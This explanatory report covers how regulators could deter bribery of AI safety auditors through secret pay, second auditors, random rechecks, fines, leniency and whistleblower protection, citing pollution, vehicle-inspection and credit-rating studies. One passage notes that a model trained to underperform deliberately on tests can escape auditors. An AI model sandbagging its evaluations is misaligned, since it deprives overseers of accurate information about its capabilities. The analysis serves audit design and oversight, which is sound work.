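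A regulator is unlikely to know which case applies, and can't tell from the total number of reported offences, because a rise could mean more offences or more honest reporting. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing auditors on different wages under the same system. Suppose most auditors earn 10, and 5% of them report an offence. Among the few who earn 0, 2% report one, and among the few who earn 20, 12% do, for an average of 7%. Since 7% is more than 5%, moving a few more auditors from the middle wage to the two extremes should reduce offences. The method needs many auditors matched at random with many developers, which advanced AI does not have.

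Ortner and Chassang illustrate their model with two cases, neither of which tested secret pay. In Operation Ampscam, New York police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to approve poor work. The officers correspond to the hard-to-bribe auditors in the model. The second case is a study of India by Iyer and colleagues, in which greater representation of women in local government led to more reports of crimes against women but fewer actual crimes.

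### A second auditor

A second auditor gives the first another reason to refuse a bribe. *Beneficial Collusion in Corruption Control* (Bac and Bag, 2005) describes a 1993 model by Kofman and Lawarrée that includes an external auditor who never takes bribes. The best contract in that model prevents collusion. In Kofman and Lawarrée's 1996 model, as in De Chiara and Manna's, the best contract can allow some collusion when the supervisor is probably honest.

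Suppose an incorruptible second auditor rechecked a fifth of audits, and the first auditor lost 150 whenever a recheck exposed a lie. Lying would then cost the first auditor 30 on average, so the reward needed to outweigh a joint stake of 100 would fall to 70.

Bac and Bag go further and argue that a principal may prefer a dishonest supervisor. In their model, the principal cannot impose fines, so the bribe that a corrupt official pays to a supervisor acts as a fine. The hope of a bribe also gives the supervisor a reason to investigate. As in Khalil and colleagues' model, this argument fails if an outside party pays the bribe.

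A second AI auditor may be as easy to bribe as the first, particularly if the same investor or cloud provider does business with both. A regulator could respond by rewarding either auditor for contradicting the other.

Suppose two auditors both have hard evidence against a model, and hiding that evidence is worth 100 in total to the bribers. If both auditors produce the evidence, the regulator pays each of them 5. If only one does, that auditor gets 60. An auditor who has promised to stay silent can earn 60 by breaking the promise while the other keeps it, so the bribers would have to pay each auditor 60, or 120 in total, which is more than the 100 they gain. The regulator pays only 10 in total when both auditors are honest, whereas it would have to offer a single auditor 100. If hiding the evidence were worth more than 120, the bribers could still pay both.

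This works only if bribed auditors are free to break their promises. Most models of collusion assume that side contracts are binding. If they are, a briber could offer a contract that takes effect only if both auditors sign. An auditor who refused would expect both to report honestly, which would earn her only 5, so a bribe of 6 each would be enough to get both to sign.

The auditors could also stage a disagreement. If one hid the evidence and the other collected 60, they would have 50 more to share than if both were honest. A fine of at least 50 on the auditor who hid it would remove this profit.

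Uncertainty about who reports first makes a non-binding deal harder to sustain. Suppose each auditor thinks there is a 25% chance that her bribed colleague will report honestly, in which case she would lose 80. She would want an extra 20 in her bribe to cover that risk. If she could see that her colleague had already passed the model, she would no longer need the extra 20. If the regulator keeps the order secret and the reports sealed until both are in, neither auditor can check whether her colleague has kept the deal before she reports.

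Stapenhurst and Clausen's design works even if auditors keep their promises. They extend it to more than two players and find that the cost of deterring bribes is inversely proportional to the number of monitors.

### Making the regulator indifferent to collusion

A regulator might make side deals harmless instead of preventing them. In *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (2006), Che and Kim redesign the payments so that the designer's revenue is the same whichever participants collude. Von Negenborn and Pollrich describe this as in effect "selling" the enterprise to the participants. In a much simplified version, a regulator might give two contractors a fixed budget for a safety study and let them keep what they don't spend. If they lied about how to divide the costs, they would only be moving money between themselves.

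Che and Kim's result applies to any coalition if the participants' private information is independent, meaning that knowing one participant's information doesn't help predict another's. Von Negenborn and Pollrich explain that if the information is correlated, the result requires at least three participants and covers only a coalition of all of them.

An audit with one developer and one auditor meets neither condition, because there are only two participants and both have information about the same model. The approach is better suited to several developers with unrelated costs competing for a safety subsidy. Even then, an outside party could bribe them to distort the result, because it would not have bought a share of the enterprise and would bear none of the cost.

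### Secrecy and repeat tests in AI audits

To use secret payments, a regulator would have to pay at least the variable part of an auditor's reward itself, since a developer that paid it would know the amount. The auditor must also be unable to prove what the regulator told her. In the coin example, an auditor who could show the developer the regulator's letter would get 20 after heads or 60 after tails, and the developer would make a profit of 30 after tails. Stapenhurst and Clausen suggest giving participants fake cards along with the real ones, so that showing a card proves nothing.

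This secrecy conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that auditors disclose their financial relationships. A regulator could publish the rules and the range of possible payments without publishing the amount drawn for each audit. But those amounts would have to stay secret after the audit too, because von Negenborn and Pollrich's result relies on the assumption that a side payment cannot depend on what the regulator pays. With only a few developers and auditors, bonuses might be easy to spot in an auditor's accounts. Combining the pay for several audits into one sum would make them harder to identify.

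Developers would also have to trust the regulator to report the draw honestly. When the auditor reports a failure in the coin example, heads costs the regulator 55, while tails costs it only 25 after it collects the developer's charge. A regulator short of money might be tempted to announce tails every time. A developer that suspected this would value the auditor's silence at 90 and be willing to offer 60 for it. Von Negenborn and Pollrich suggest using an external randomising device, or adjusting the auditor's base pay so that every draw costs the regulator the same.

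Charging one developer 35 and giving another 35 for the same failure would probably lead to legal challenges. Ortner and Chassang's approach avoids this because it varies only the auditors' pay. But, like paying experts for accuracy, it depends on the regulator discovering false reports later.

A second auditor is useful only if both auditors can find the same evidence. They would need the same version of the model, equal access to it, and full records of the prompts and settings used in each test. Otherwise, an auditor caught hiding a failure could blame the different results on a model update or chance.

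Even with identical access, honest auditors will sometimes disagree. In the earlier example, 20% of models should fail and an auditor finds the evidence half the time. If the two auditors' chances are independent, then in one audit in twenty a given auditor will honestly miss a failure that her colleague finds. The fine of 50 for hiding evidence would therefore cost an honest auditor 2.5 per audit on average, and the regulator would have to raise her basic fee to compensate. If auditors had to save complete transcripts, the regulator could fine only auditors whose own records contained the evidence, but a bribed auditor might then avoid running the test that would produce it.

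## Random checks, fines and informants when only some developers can be checked

Several of the schemes described so far depend on the regulator later discovering some false reports. A regulator that can check only some developers has to decide how many to check, which ones, and how heavily to fine those it catches. It can also encourage people who know about a bribe to come forward.

### How large the fines must be

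Suppose the regulator's own inspectors recheck a quarter of certified models, picked at random, and recognise a false certificate 80% of the time. A false certificate then has a 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% chance of being caught. In the certificate example, a false pass is worth $40 million to the developer and $60 million to an outside party. A regulator that considered only the developer would set the fine at $200 million, because the expected fine of $40 million would equal the developer's gain.

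The outside party could undo this by paying the developer 10 to go ahead. The developer would then be 10 better off on average, and the outside party would still have 50 left, some of which could go to the auditor. To leave the group no profit, the regulator has to satisfy this condition:

chance of getting caught × total fines on everyone involved ≥ joint stake

Side payments do not appear in the condition because they only move money around within the group. If the expected fines are smaller than the joint stake, the group has a surplus that it can divide so that every member gains. If they are at least as large, every possible division leaves somebody no better off. With a 20% chance of getting caught, the fines must therefore total 500. (If a failed recheck also cancelled the certificate before anyone had profited from it, 400 would be enough.)

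The fine has the same effect whichever party to the deal pays it. If the developer alone faces a fine of 500, it will want at least 60 from the outside party, which is all that party stands to gain. The regulator therefore needs to estimate how much outside parties stand to gain, but it doesn't need to know who they are.

However, a fine on the developer will not deter an outside party who bribes the auditor without the developer's knowledge. Only the auditor's own penalty can deter that bribe, and it would have to be 300 to offset the outside party's stake of 60.

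A developer's limited wealth or a legal cap may also keep the fine below 500. If the developer can pay only 300, the regulator must either raise the chance of getting caught to one third, which means checking about 42% of models instead of 25%, or find a way to fine the outside party or the auditor the remaining 200.

Repeated checks can also make up for a low fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of an organisation's 20 data controls each year and spots a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of finding a given deficiency is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. By the same formula, three yearly checks with a 20% chance each would expose 49% of false certificates, and fines of about 205 would be enough. But the developer would have to keep the tested version and its logs for three years, and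 each check would need a fresh chance of finding what earlier checks missed. A model trained to underperform on a particular test might go undetected every time that test is run.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends improving detection and choosing targets better rather than adding auditors. In the formula, doubling the detection rate has the same effect as doubling the number of inspections, so the advice depends on the claim that automated checks improve detection at almost no cost. That may be true of data controls, but it is less likely to be true of AI models, given how often the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment failed to spot deliberate underperformance.

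### Bribing the inspector

The condition also assumes that inspectors are honest. As in the cost example, a developer that is caught would pay the inspector almost as much as the fine to keep quiet. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) shows that a heavier punishment for a manager raises the bribe he may offer his auditor, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. In the paper's model, external auditors are honest but expensive, and the best contract may be to send them in at random. An AI regulator could similarly reserve a small, trusted staff for random rechecks and leave routine audits to private firms.

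Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, calculate how much corrupt inspectors weaken deterrence. In their example, officials detect 11% of offenders and the fine is $10,000, so the expected fine of $1,100 deters anyone who would gain less than that from the offence. If officials accept bribes of 70% of the fine, offenders expect to pay less. If officials also extort money from some innocent people by threatening to frame them, people who obey the law expect to pay something too, which narrows the difference further. With both effects, only people who would gain less than $539 are deterred.

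Polinsky and Shavell conclude that fines for giving and taking bribes should be as high as possible, though in their model an offender's wealth limits the fine. They point out that even a penalty that fails to stop a bribe has some value, because the offender risks the penalty as well as paying the bribe.

### Why fines can be too high

Inspectors also make honest mistakes. If they sometimes accuse developers who did nothing wrong, a very large fine can drive honest developers out of the scheme. Let p be the chance that a dishonest developer has to pay the fine, e the chance that an honest one has to pay it by mistake, and v the amount an honest developer gains from joining the scheme before allowing for such mistakes. A workable fine must then satisfy

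joint stake / (p − e) ≤ fine ≤ v / e

The lower bound uses the difference between p and e because a developer that might be fined even if it is honest has less to lose by cheating. The upper bound is the participation constraint, above which an honest developer does better by staying out.

Suppose the scheme is worth 8 to an honest developer, and inspectors still check a quarter of models. If they wrongly accuse 4% of the honest developers they check, e is 1%. The table shows the limits for different error rates.

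| Honest developers wrongly accused when checked | Lowest fine that deters the developer alone | Lowest fine that deters the developer and outside party | Highest fine an honest developer will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 500 | No limit |
| 4% | 211 | 526 | 800 |
| 8% | 222 | 556 | 400 |

At an error rate of 8%, no fine can both deter the group and keep honest developers in the scheme. A regulator that overlooked the outside party would wrongly conclude that any fine between 222 and 400 works.

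An independent second check before any fine would help. Suppose it cleared three-quarters of the wrongly accused developers, but also a tenth of the guilty ones. If the original error rate were 8%, the chance of fining a guilty developer (p) would fall from 20% to 18%, and the chance of fining an innocent one (e) would fall from 2% to 0.5%. Any fine between about 571 and 1,600 would then work.

The upper bound also depends on what a developer loses by going without a certificate. A voluntary certificate that only protects developers from some lawsuits may be worth little to them, so even a small risk of a wrongful fine could deter them from seeking it. If they need the certificate to sell their models at all, they will accept a much larger risk, though those with the smallest profits may still leave.

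Courts set a further limit because they punish people they believe to be guilty, whereas in economists' models it can be best to punish suspicious results even if everyone is honest (Chassang and Ortner, 2022, *Regulating Collusion*). Chassang and Ortner translate the legal standards of proof into rough odds of guilt. A civil court typically requires guilt to be more likely than not, a stricter civil standard requires about two to one, and a criminal court about ten to one.

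In the example with a 4% error rate, a model with a false certificate is 20 times as likely to fail a recheck as one with an honest certificate. If a fifth of all certificates are false, the odds are five to one that a developer whose model fails is guilty, which is enough for a civil court. If deterrence reduces the share of false certificates to 2%, the odds fall to about 0.4 to one, and the developer is probably innocent. The same evidence becomes less convincing as bribery becomes rarer. Chassang and Ortner conclude that punishment based on beliefs about guilt cannot eliminate misconduct. A regulator could get closer with evidence that honest developers almost never produce, such as a record of a secret payment.

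### Random and targeted checks

Checking every developer at the same rate can deter some developers but not others. Suppose ten developers each belong to a group with a joint stake of 100. Five can pay fines of 500, and five can pay only 250. Checking a quarter of the developers deters the first five, but the other five face an expected fine of only 50. To deter all ten at a uniform rate, the regulator has to check five per round. If it instead checks a quarter of the richer developers and half of the poorer ones, it needs an average of 3.75 checks per round.

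*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies this problem for a firm that audits people who try to game an automated decision. If the firm must use a single audit rate, it usually does best to deter those who would lose the most if caught and tolerate cheating by the rest, because auditing enough to deter everyone costs too much. Some cheating can therefore remain even when the audits are working as intended.

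The regulator could also concentrate on the reports most likely to be false. In the cost example, it needed to audit only claims of high costs, because no developer had a reason to falsely claim low costs. This helps less with certificates. Nine in ten audits should end in a pass, so checking only passes would save few checks. It would also miss any failure that a rival bribed an auditor to report.

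A regulator could narrow its choice further by looking for warning signs, such as a pass mark that changed after the first results. Suppose it can check 25 of every 100 certified models, and the signs appear in 70% of false certificates and 15% of honest ones. If nearly all certificates are honest, about 15 of the 100 will show the signs, so the regulator can check all of those and pick 10 of the others at random. The chance of catching a false certificate rises from 20% to about 59%, and fines of 170 are enough.

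However, a briber who knows the warning signs can ask for a report without them. Only the random checks could then catch the group, so the chance of getting caught would fall to about 9% and the fines would have to exceed 1,000. Uniform checks are therefore safer if the signs are easy to avoid. If avoiding them is expensive, for instance because the auditor would have to run the full set of tests and then forge the transcripts, targeting can work even when everyone knows what the regulator is looking for.

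Chassang and Ortner describe "safe tests" for price-fixing, meaning tests that honestly competing firms are almost certain to pass. They cite research showing that such tests do not encourage firms to form cartels, even when cartels can adapt to them. A safe test in AI auditing would have to look for something an honest auditor would never do, such as certifying a model whose saved transcripts contain more harmful answers than the limit allows. A changed digital fingerprint would not qualify, because routine updates also change the fingerprint.

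### Committing to checks that find nothing

If the threat of checks deters all bribery, every check finds an honest developer, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to stop checking. Suppose a check costs the regulator 5, discovering a false certificate is worth 50 to it, and it keeps none of the fine. If checks detect 80% of false certificates, a check is worthwhile only when at least one certificate in eight is false. When fewer are false, the regulator prefers not to check, and bribery becomes profitable again. The share of false certificates therefore settles at one in eight if the regulator decides case by case whether to check.

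Higher fines do not reduce the share of false certificates. With fines of 500, the regulator would check a quarter of models, just enough to leave the group indifferent between bribery and honesty. With fines of 1,000, it would check only an eighth, and one certificate in eight would still be false. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI oversight and identifies it as the "paradox of penalties". A larger penalty makes the auditor check less often, while compliance depends only on the auditor's own costs and benefits.

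A regulator that could commit to checking a quarter of models would escape this problem. It could announce the rate in advance, pay for the checks from a separate budget, pick the models in a public draw and publish the number of checks it completed. Developers would find it harder to verify a promise to investigate suspicious reports, especially if the regulator kept secret what it treats as suspicious. An outside body could later review the regulator's decisions about which reports to investigate, but it would have to be as hard to bribe as the inspectors.

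### Immunity for the first to confess

A recheck can show that a certificate is false, but it is unlikely to reveal who paid for it. The people who took part in the deal know, so a leniency programme offers immunity or a lower penalty to the first of them to confess and provide evidence.

Leniency is a standard tool against price-fixing cartels. The US Department of Justice created its leniency programme in 1978. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports that MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel of truck manufacturers to which it belonged. The European Commission fined the other members a total of €2.93 billion in 2016.

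Chassang and Ortner explain that without leniency, nobody in a cartel gains by providing evidence. With leniency, silence is still the best choice for a member who is sure that the others will stay silent, but confessing first is safer for one who has doubts. Suppose an auditor took a bribe of 25 and would lose 50 if the regulator exposed her. If nobody confesses, she has a 20% chance of exposure, so she loses 10 on average. If the developer confesses first, she loses 50. If she confesses first, she only has to hand back the bribe. She should therefore confess if she thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that the developer will.

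The regulator could raise that fear by telling her that her certificates look suspicious, even if its evidence would not persuade a court. Chassang and Ortner suggest studying this use of weak evidence in price-fixing cases, but leave open how much a regulator should reveal and to whom.

An outside party beyond the regulator's reach has no fine to escape, so it has no reason to confess. But the auditor or developer could identify it, which might allow a prosecutor or another government to act. The offer of immunity can also make bribery less risky for someone who plans to confess at the first sign of trouble. Strict conditions would limit this abuse, but Chassang and Ortner cite a warning from research that people may not come forward if they are unsure whether they qualify. For example, a requirement to confess promptly could discourage someone who has already hesitated.

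### Rewards for whistleblowers

People who took no bribe may also notice something wrong. Suppose five employees know enough to expose the false certificate, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. Randomly checking a quarter of models gives a 20% chance of catching the group, and the possibility of a report from these employees raises it to 38%. Fines of about 263 would then deter the group, and the developer that can pay only 300 could afford them.

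Rewards could make reports more likely and also raise the amount needed to keep employees silent. If the first of the five employees to report would receive 20, the group would have to offer each of them at least 20 to stay silent, or 100 in total. That would use up the whole joint stake, while the regulator would pay at most one reward. As with two auditors, this assumes that the employees are free to break any promise of silence. It also assumes that several people know, which may not be true if one scorer can secretly change the four marks that decide a result.

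The evidence on rewards comes from other fields. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Nyreröd and Spagnolo on US programmes, including in financial regulation, which suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips. More good tips should make fraud more likely to be caught, but the number of tips doesn't measure how many frauds the rewards prevent. It also doesn't show how employees of AI developers would respond, because some own shares in their employer that could be worth more than the reward.

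### Bounty hunters who sell their silence

A more ambitious proposal, fine-insured bounties, would let anyone investigate an offence and claim part of the fine for proving it. Potential offenders would have to carry insurance to cover their fines. A developer that could pay only 300 itself might then face a fine of 500, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect it before setting the premium.

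The main objection to bounties is that a hunter could sell the evidence to the offender instead of reporting it. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, an essay in favour of bounties, gives the example of a laboratory secretly training a dangerous AI model, which would owe a $50 million fine if reported. The hunter might receive $10 million for reporting it, but the laboratory could offer $15 million for silence.

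Giving the hunter the whole fine would defeat that offer, but the laboratory may also want to save its project, and outside parties may contribute to the bribe. In the certificate example, the group would avoid a fine of 500 and keep a certificate worth 100, so it could pay up to 600 for silence. Insurance does not remove the incentive, because an insurer that would have to pay the fine is another outside party with a large stake in hiding the offence.

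A deal for silence is also hard to enforce. Polinsky and Shavell note that an official who has taken a bribe could come back for more, so the offender might refuse to pay. The official can solve this by handing over the evidence or by having a reputation to protect. But evidence about an AI model is usually a digital file, so a developer could never be certain that a hunter had kept no copy. Competition between hunters would add to the risk, because paying one would not stop another from finding the same evidence.

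Bounties could also attract false accusations. Extinction Bounties argues that hunters have little reason to make baseless claims because they earn nothing without a conviction, but this deters them less if they can forge evidence. Polinsky and Shavell find that larger rewards make officials less willing to take bribes but more willing to frame innocent people, so the best reward may be too small to prevent all bribery. Extinction Bounties acknowledges that large fines for vaguely defined offences could also discourage legitimate research.

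### Legal protection for AI employees

An employee who reports a developer may lose a job or valuable shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked almost $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report violations of the law, and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

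Bribery for a false certificate would often be illegal, but an employee is more likely to see a shortened test or an odd invoice than the bribe itself. Either of those could be lawful, so an employee who reported one might have no protection under laws that protect only reports of illegal conduct.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, whose reporting duties began in January 2026, goes further. According to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, it prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who report critical risks, and requires employers to provide an anonymous way to report violations or substantial public dangers. Once an employee proves a violation, the company must show that it had independent, legitimate reasons for what it did. But late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection,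 according to Winshell's (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A narrow definition is especially weak against third-party bribery, because the person who notices a payment may work in the developer's accounts department, or for the auditor or cloud provider.

In New York, Attorney General Letitia James asked AI workers on 17 September 2026 to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office has a confidential website for complaints and, from January 2027, will be able to sue developers that break the RAISE Act (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*). In the European Union, a 2019 directive requires member states to provide safe reporting channels and protect people who report breaches of EU law.

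A US federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond adequately to specific dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

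The bill would not pay whistleblowers rewards. Legal 500 notes that another federal law, the False Claims Act, lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and may entitle them to compensation if the government recovers money. That law could apply to a developer that overstated its costs to obtain a federal subsidy, but it would be harder to use against a false safety certificate, which might cost the government nothing.

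## Who chooses and pays the auditor: evidence from other industries

Fines and whistleblowers can deter or expose secret payments, but a firm that hires its own auditor may not need to make one. If it dislikes a report, it can hire a more lenient auditor next time, so auditors who want to keep their clients have a reason to be lenient. The evidence on how much this matters comes from factories, cars and bonds, so applying it to AI developers requires further argument.

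### The pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat no longer choose or pay their auditors. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a private firm, which visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

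The system had strict formal safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

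The experiment covered all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half joined a new system for two years, and the rest carried on as before. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

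Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as meeting the limit for particulates (soot and dust), and had put 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

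The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still put 39% of particulate readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' rechecks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported fewer passes under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to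 chance.

The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an accurate report put them at much greater risk of severe penalties than it did plants slightly over the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

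### Which of the changes worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of each one. Accuracy pay is a partial exception because it started in the second year. Reported pollution at these plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. Reports on the other plants showed no such jump. This suggests that accuracy pay made auditors more honest, although something else may have changed at the same time.

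The evidence that the rechecks helped is weaker. When the colleges began to recheck plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked reported more accurately on plants in that system. Duflo and colleagues think these firms had realised that those plants could be rechecked too.

No similar evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment. The case for combining them with the other changes is based on reasoning about incentives. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Rechecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Random assignment would not be enough if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

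The bonus was small compared with the rewards that Tirole's theory requires. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter lost 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit. A plant threatened with closure could presumably have paid more, yet false reports became much rarer. Auditors may also have feared losing their certification, or plants may have found it hard to make a deal with an auditor they had not chosen. Two years may also have been too short for new corrupt relationships to form. Duflo and colleagues warn that the benefits could fade if, for example, the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

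The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution control, and the benefits at $7,300, but they describe these figures as far from definitive.

The rechecks are likely to be the most useful part of the package against third-party bribery. Random assignment and central payment take away a plant's power to reward or dismiss its auditor, but an outside party never had that power and can still approach the auditor once the regulator has picked one. A recheck compares the report with the facts, so it can expose a false report whoever bribed the auditor.

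### Why certifiers compete on leniency

In vehicle inspection, certifiers compete for customers, many of whom care more about passing an emissions test than about how much their cars pollute. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State, most of them repair shops. Facilities with more competitors passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New businesses responded to competition with more leniency than established ones did.

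A shop that inspects cars leniently doesn't need a cash bribe, because it can expect the driver to return for servicing and repairs, which may be worth thousands of dollars a year. An AI auditor that hopes to sell consulting to a developer has a similar reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions the consulting.

The effect in New York was small. One more competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by less than 0.1 percentage points, from 93%, according to Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*. They argue that the market was already so competitive that one more rival made little difference. Their own study is of Chile, where a single company serves about half of the local markets and the government decides when another may enter.

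In a study of more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, a new competitor raised the pass rate for emissions tests at existing companies from 90% to about 95%, so these companies failed only about half as many polluting cars. The pass rate rose most when a market went from one company to two. It began to rise at least six months before the new company opened, which suggests that existing companies were already trying to win a reputation for easy passes.

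Air pollution rose by about 20% in markets with a new competitor. The government mainly added companies where the number of vehicles was growing, and that growth could account for some of the rise in pollution. It is less likely to explain the higher pass rates, because Barahona and colleagues compared results for the same vehicles over time.

They explain the change with a model of two inspection stations that charge the same fixed fee. Suppose the fee is $30 and 100 drivers need a test. If only one station is lenient, it attracts two-thirds of them, while the rest prefer the shorter queue at the honest one. Leniency costs a station $8 per customer in expected penalties. These invented figures give the following earnings:

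| | Other station is honest | Other station is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest station earns | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Lenient station earns | $1,467 | $1,100 |

The stations earn most if both are honest, but a station that expects the other to be lenient should be lenient too. If it thinks the other is equally likely to be honest or lenient, it would earn about $1,283 on average from leniency and $1,250 from honesty, so leniency is the safer choice. A company that owned both stations would earn $3,000 if both were honest and $2,200 if both were lenient. With no rival to win customers from, it would have no reason to cheat.

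The model does not include an outside party, but one could cheaply make both stations lenient. Suppose both are honest and each expects the other to stay that way. A bribe of $34 is enough to make one of them lenient. The other would then follow without a bribe, because it would earn $1,100 instead of $1,000. If the station offered the bribe foresaw this, it would want at least $400, because its earnings would fall from $1,500 to $1,100.

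Barahona and colleagues recommend that governments let companies bid for each market and award it to a single winner, as Ireland, Portugal and Spain already do. Alternatively, a government could assign drivers to stations and tax those who switch. However, anyone who bribes a single certifier controls every certificate in the market. Barahona and colleagues also acknowledge that an employee could take bribes without the owner's knowledge.

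Competition does not always reward leniency. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. In the Chilean model, some stations may return to honesty when there are many competitors, because leniency no longer attracts enough extra customers to be worth the risk. An AI developer might pay more for a strict auditor if its customers or insurers knew which auditors were strict and cared about it.

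### Credit ratings before and after 2008

Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of the resulting bias. One of them, Griffin and Tang (2011), compared how two teams at one agency judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt and were central to the 2008 financial crisis. The team that monitored the securities was more accurate than the team with closer ties to the business side, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore seems to have had better information than its ratings reflected.

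Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency was likely to have more business at stake. As in vehicle inspection, competition may have made the problem worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Bennett and colleagues point out that this was not explicitly illegal, though it gave investors less accurate information.

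Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency mistakenly gives a weak bond a good rating 10% of the time. If the agencies' mistakes are independent, an issuer that consults two of them and publishes only the better rating will get a good rating for a weak bond 19% of the time. Bennett and colleagues cite a model by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) in which one agency can serve the market better than two when agencies can manipulate information.

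Reforms after the financial crisis still let issuers choose and pay their rating agencies. Under a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general, the agencies had to be paid upfront for ratings. An agency paid in advance has less to lose by giving an unwelcome rating, but the issuer can still choose another agency next time. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law, restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. In financial auditing, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not include it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. These accounts do not show whether ratings became more accurate.

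Making investors pay for credit ratings would not remove every conflict of interest, because investors who already hold a bond gain from a high rating and those who have bet against it gain from a low one. If an AI developer's investors paid for its audits, the auditor would still depend on people who wanted the developer to pass.

### Cash bribes in Mexico City

Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, estimated that 9.6% of car owners in Mexico City bribed inspectors directly, paying about $20 to get around an emissions test that officially cost about $16. In a 2012 working version, Oliva described this share as a minimum for owners of older cars.

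The city had tried to make its tests hard to fake. The equipment sent readings straight to a computer, cameras filmed the test centres and officials made unannounced inspections. But technicians still had to type in each car's details, so for a bribe they could test a clean car's exhaust and record the result under a dirty car's details.

Oliva found evidence of these swaps in the city's own records for 2003. Two readings from the same car are usually more alike than readings from different cars, so if a centre used one clean car for several customers, consecutive tests would look unusually similar even though the records listed very different vehicles. By this measure, 63 of the city's 80 centres took bribes. The method can't identify which drivers paid, so she estimated their number by comparing actual pass rates with those expected from centres that showed little sign of cheating. In 2002,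 newspaper reporters had already taken a polluting car to seven centres and bought a certificate at six of them, for between $5 and $40.

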